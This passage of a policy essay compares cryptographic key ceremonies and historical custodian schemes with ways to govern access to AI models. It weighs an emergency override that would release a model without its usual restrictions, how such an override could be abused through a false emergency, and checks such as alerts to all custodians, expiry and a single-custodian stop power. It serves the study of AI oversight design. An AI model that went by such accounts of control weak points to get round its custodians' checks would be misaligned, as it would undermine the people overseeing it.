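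Staff can thus use a drill in place of an officer's key. Staff willing to be caught could use the root key without any outsider, and the officers' real power is to make sure that they would be caught. The temporary key has a further limit, because it works only after operators around the world have accepted it. Processors offer no such protection, because they run a model's weights for whoever loads them.

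The American custodians of the 1950s lost most of their power to an emergency rule that the military itself could invoke. PTI's override has a similar flaw, because PTI's own managers would normally decide whether an emergency exists. Davies acknowledged that before 2020 nobody had properly defined the conditions for holding a ceremony without the required officers. PTI then drew up a graded list of options.

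Governments have the strongest argument for an override in AI. A country under a severe cyberattack might want a model without its usual restrictions within minutes, and would not accept a delay because one custodian could not be reached. Custodians could approve that use in advance, for named defenders and a limited time, much as PTI signed nine months of material at once. Whoever held the advance approval could then falsely declare an emergency. To reduce that temptation, every use of the override could alert all the custodians at once and expire after a few hours unless they renewed it. They would also need the power to stop the model in the meantime, which any one of them could be allowed to use alone.

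Davies considered another remedy, adding more sites. Extra sites would make it less likely that one disaster disabled the system, but each would cost money, need staff and give an intruder another target. Each site would also go unused for longer between ceremonies, giving someone more time to tamper with it unseen. An AI company that kept spare sets of custodians for emergencies would face the same tradeoff. If it rarely called on them, it could not be sure they would still recognize a genuine request or refuse a false one.
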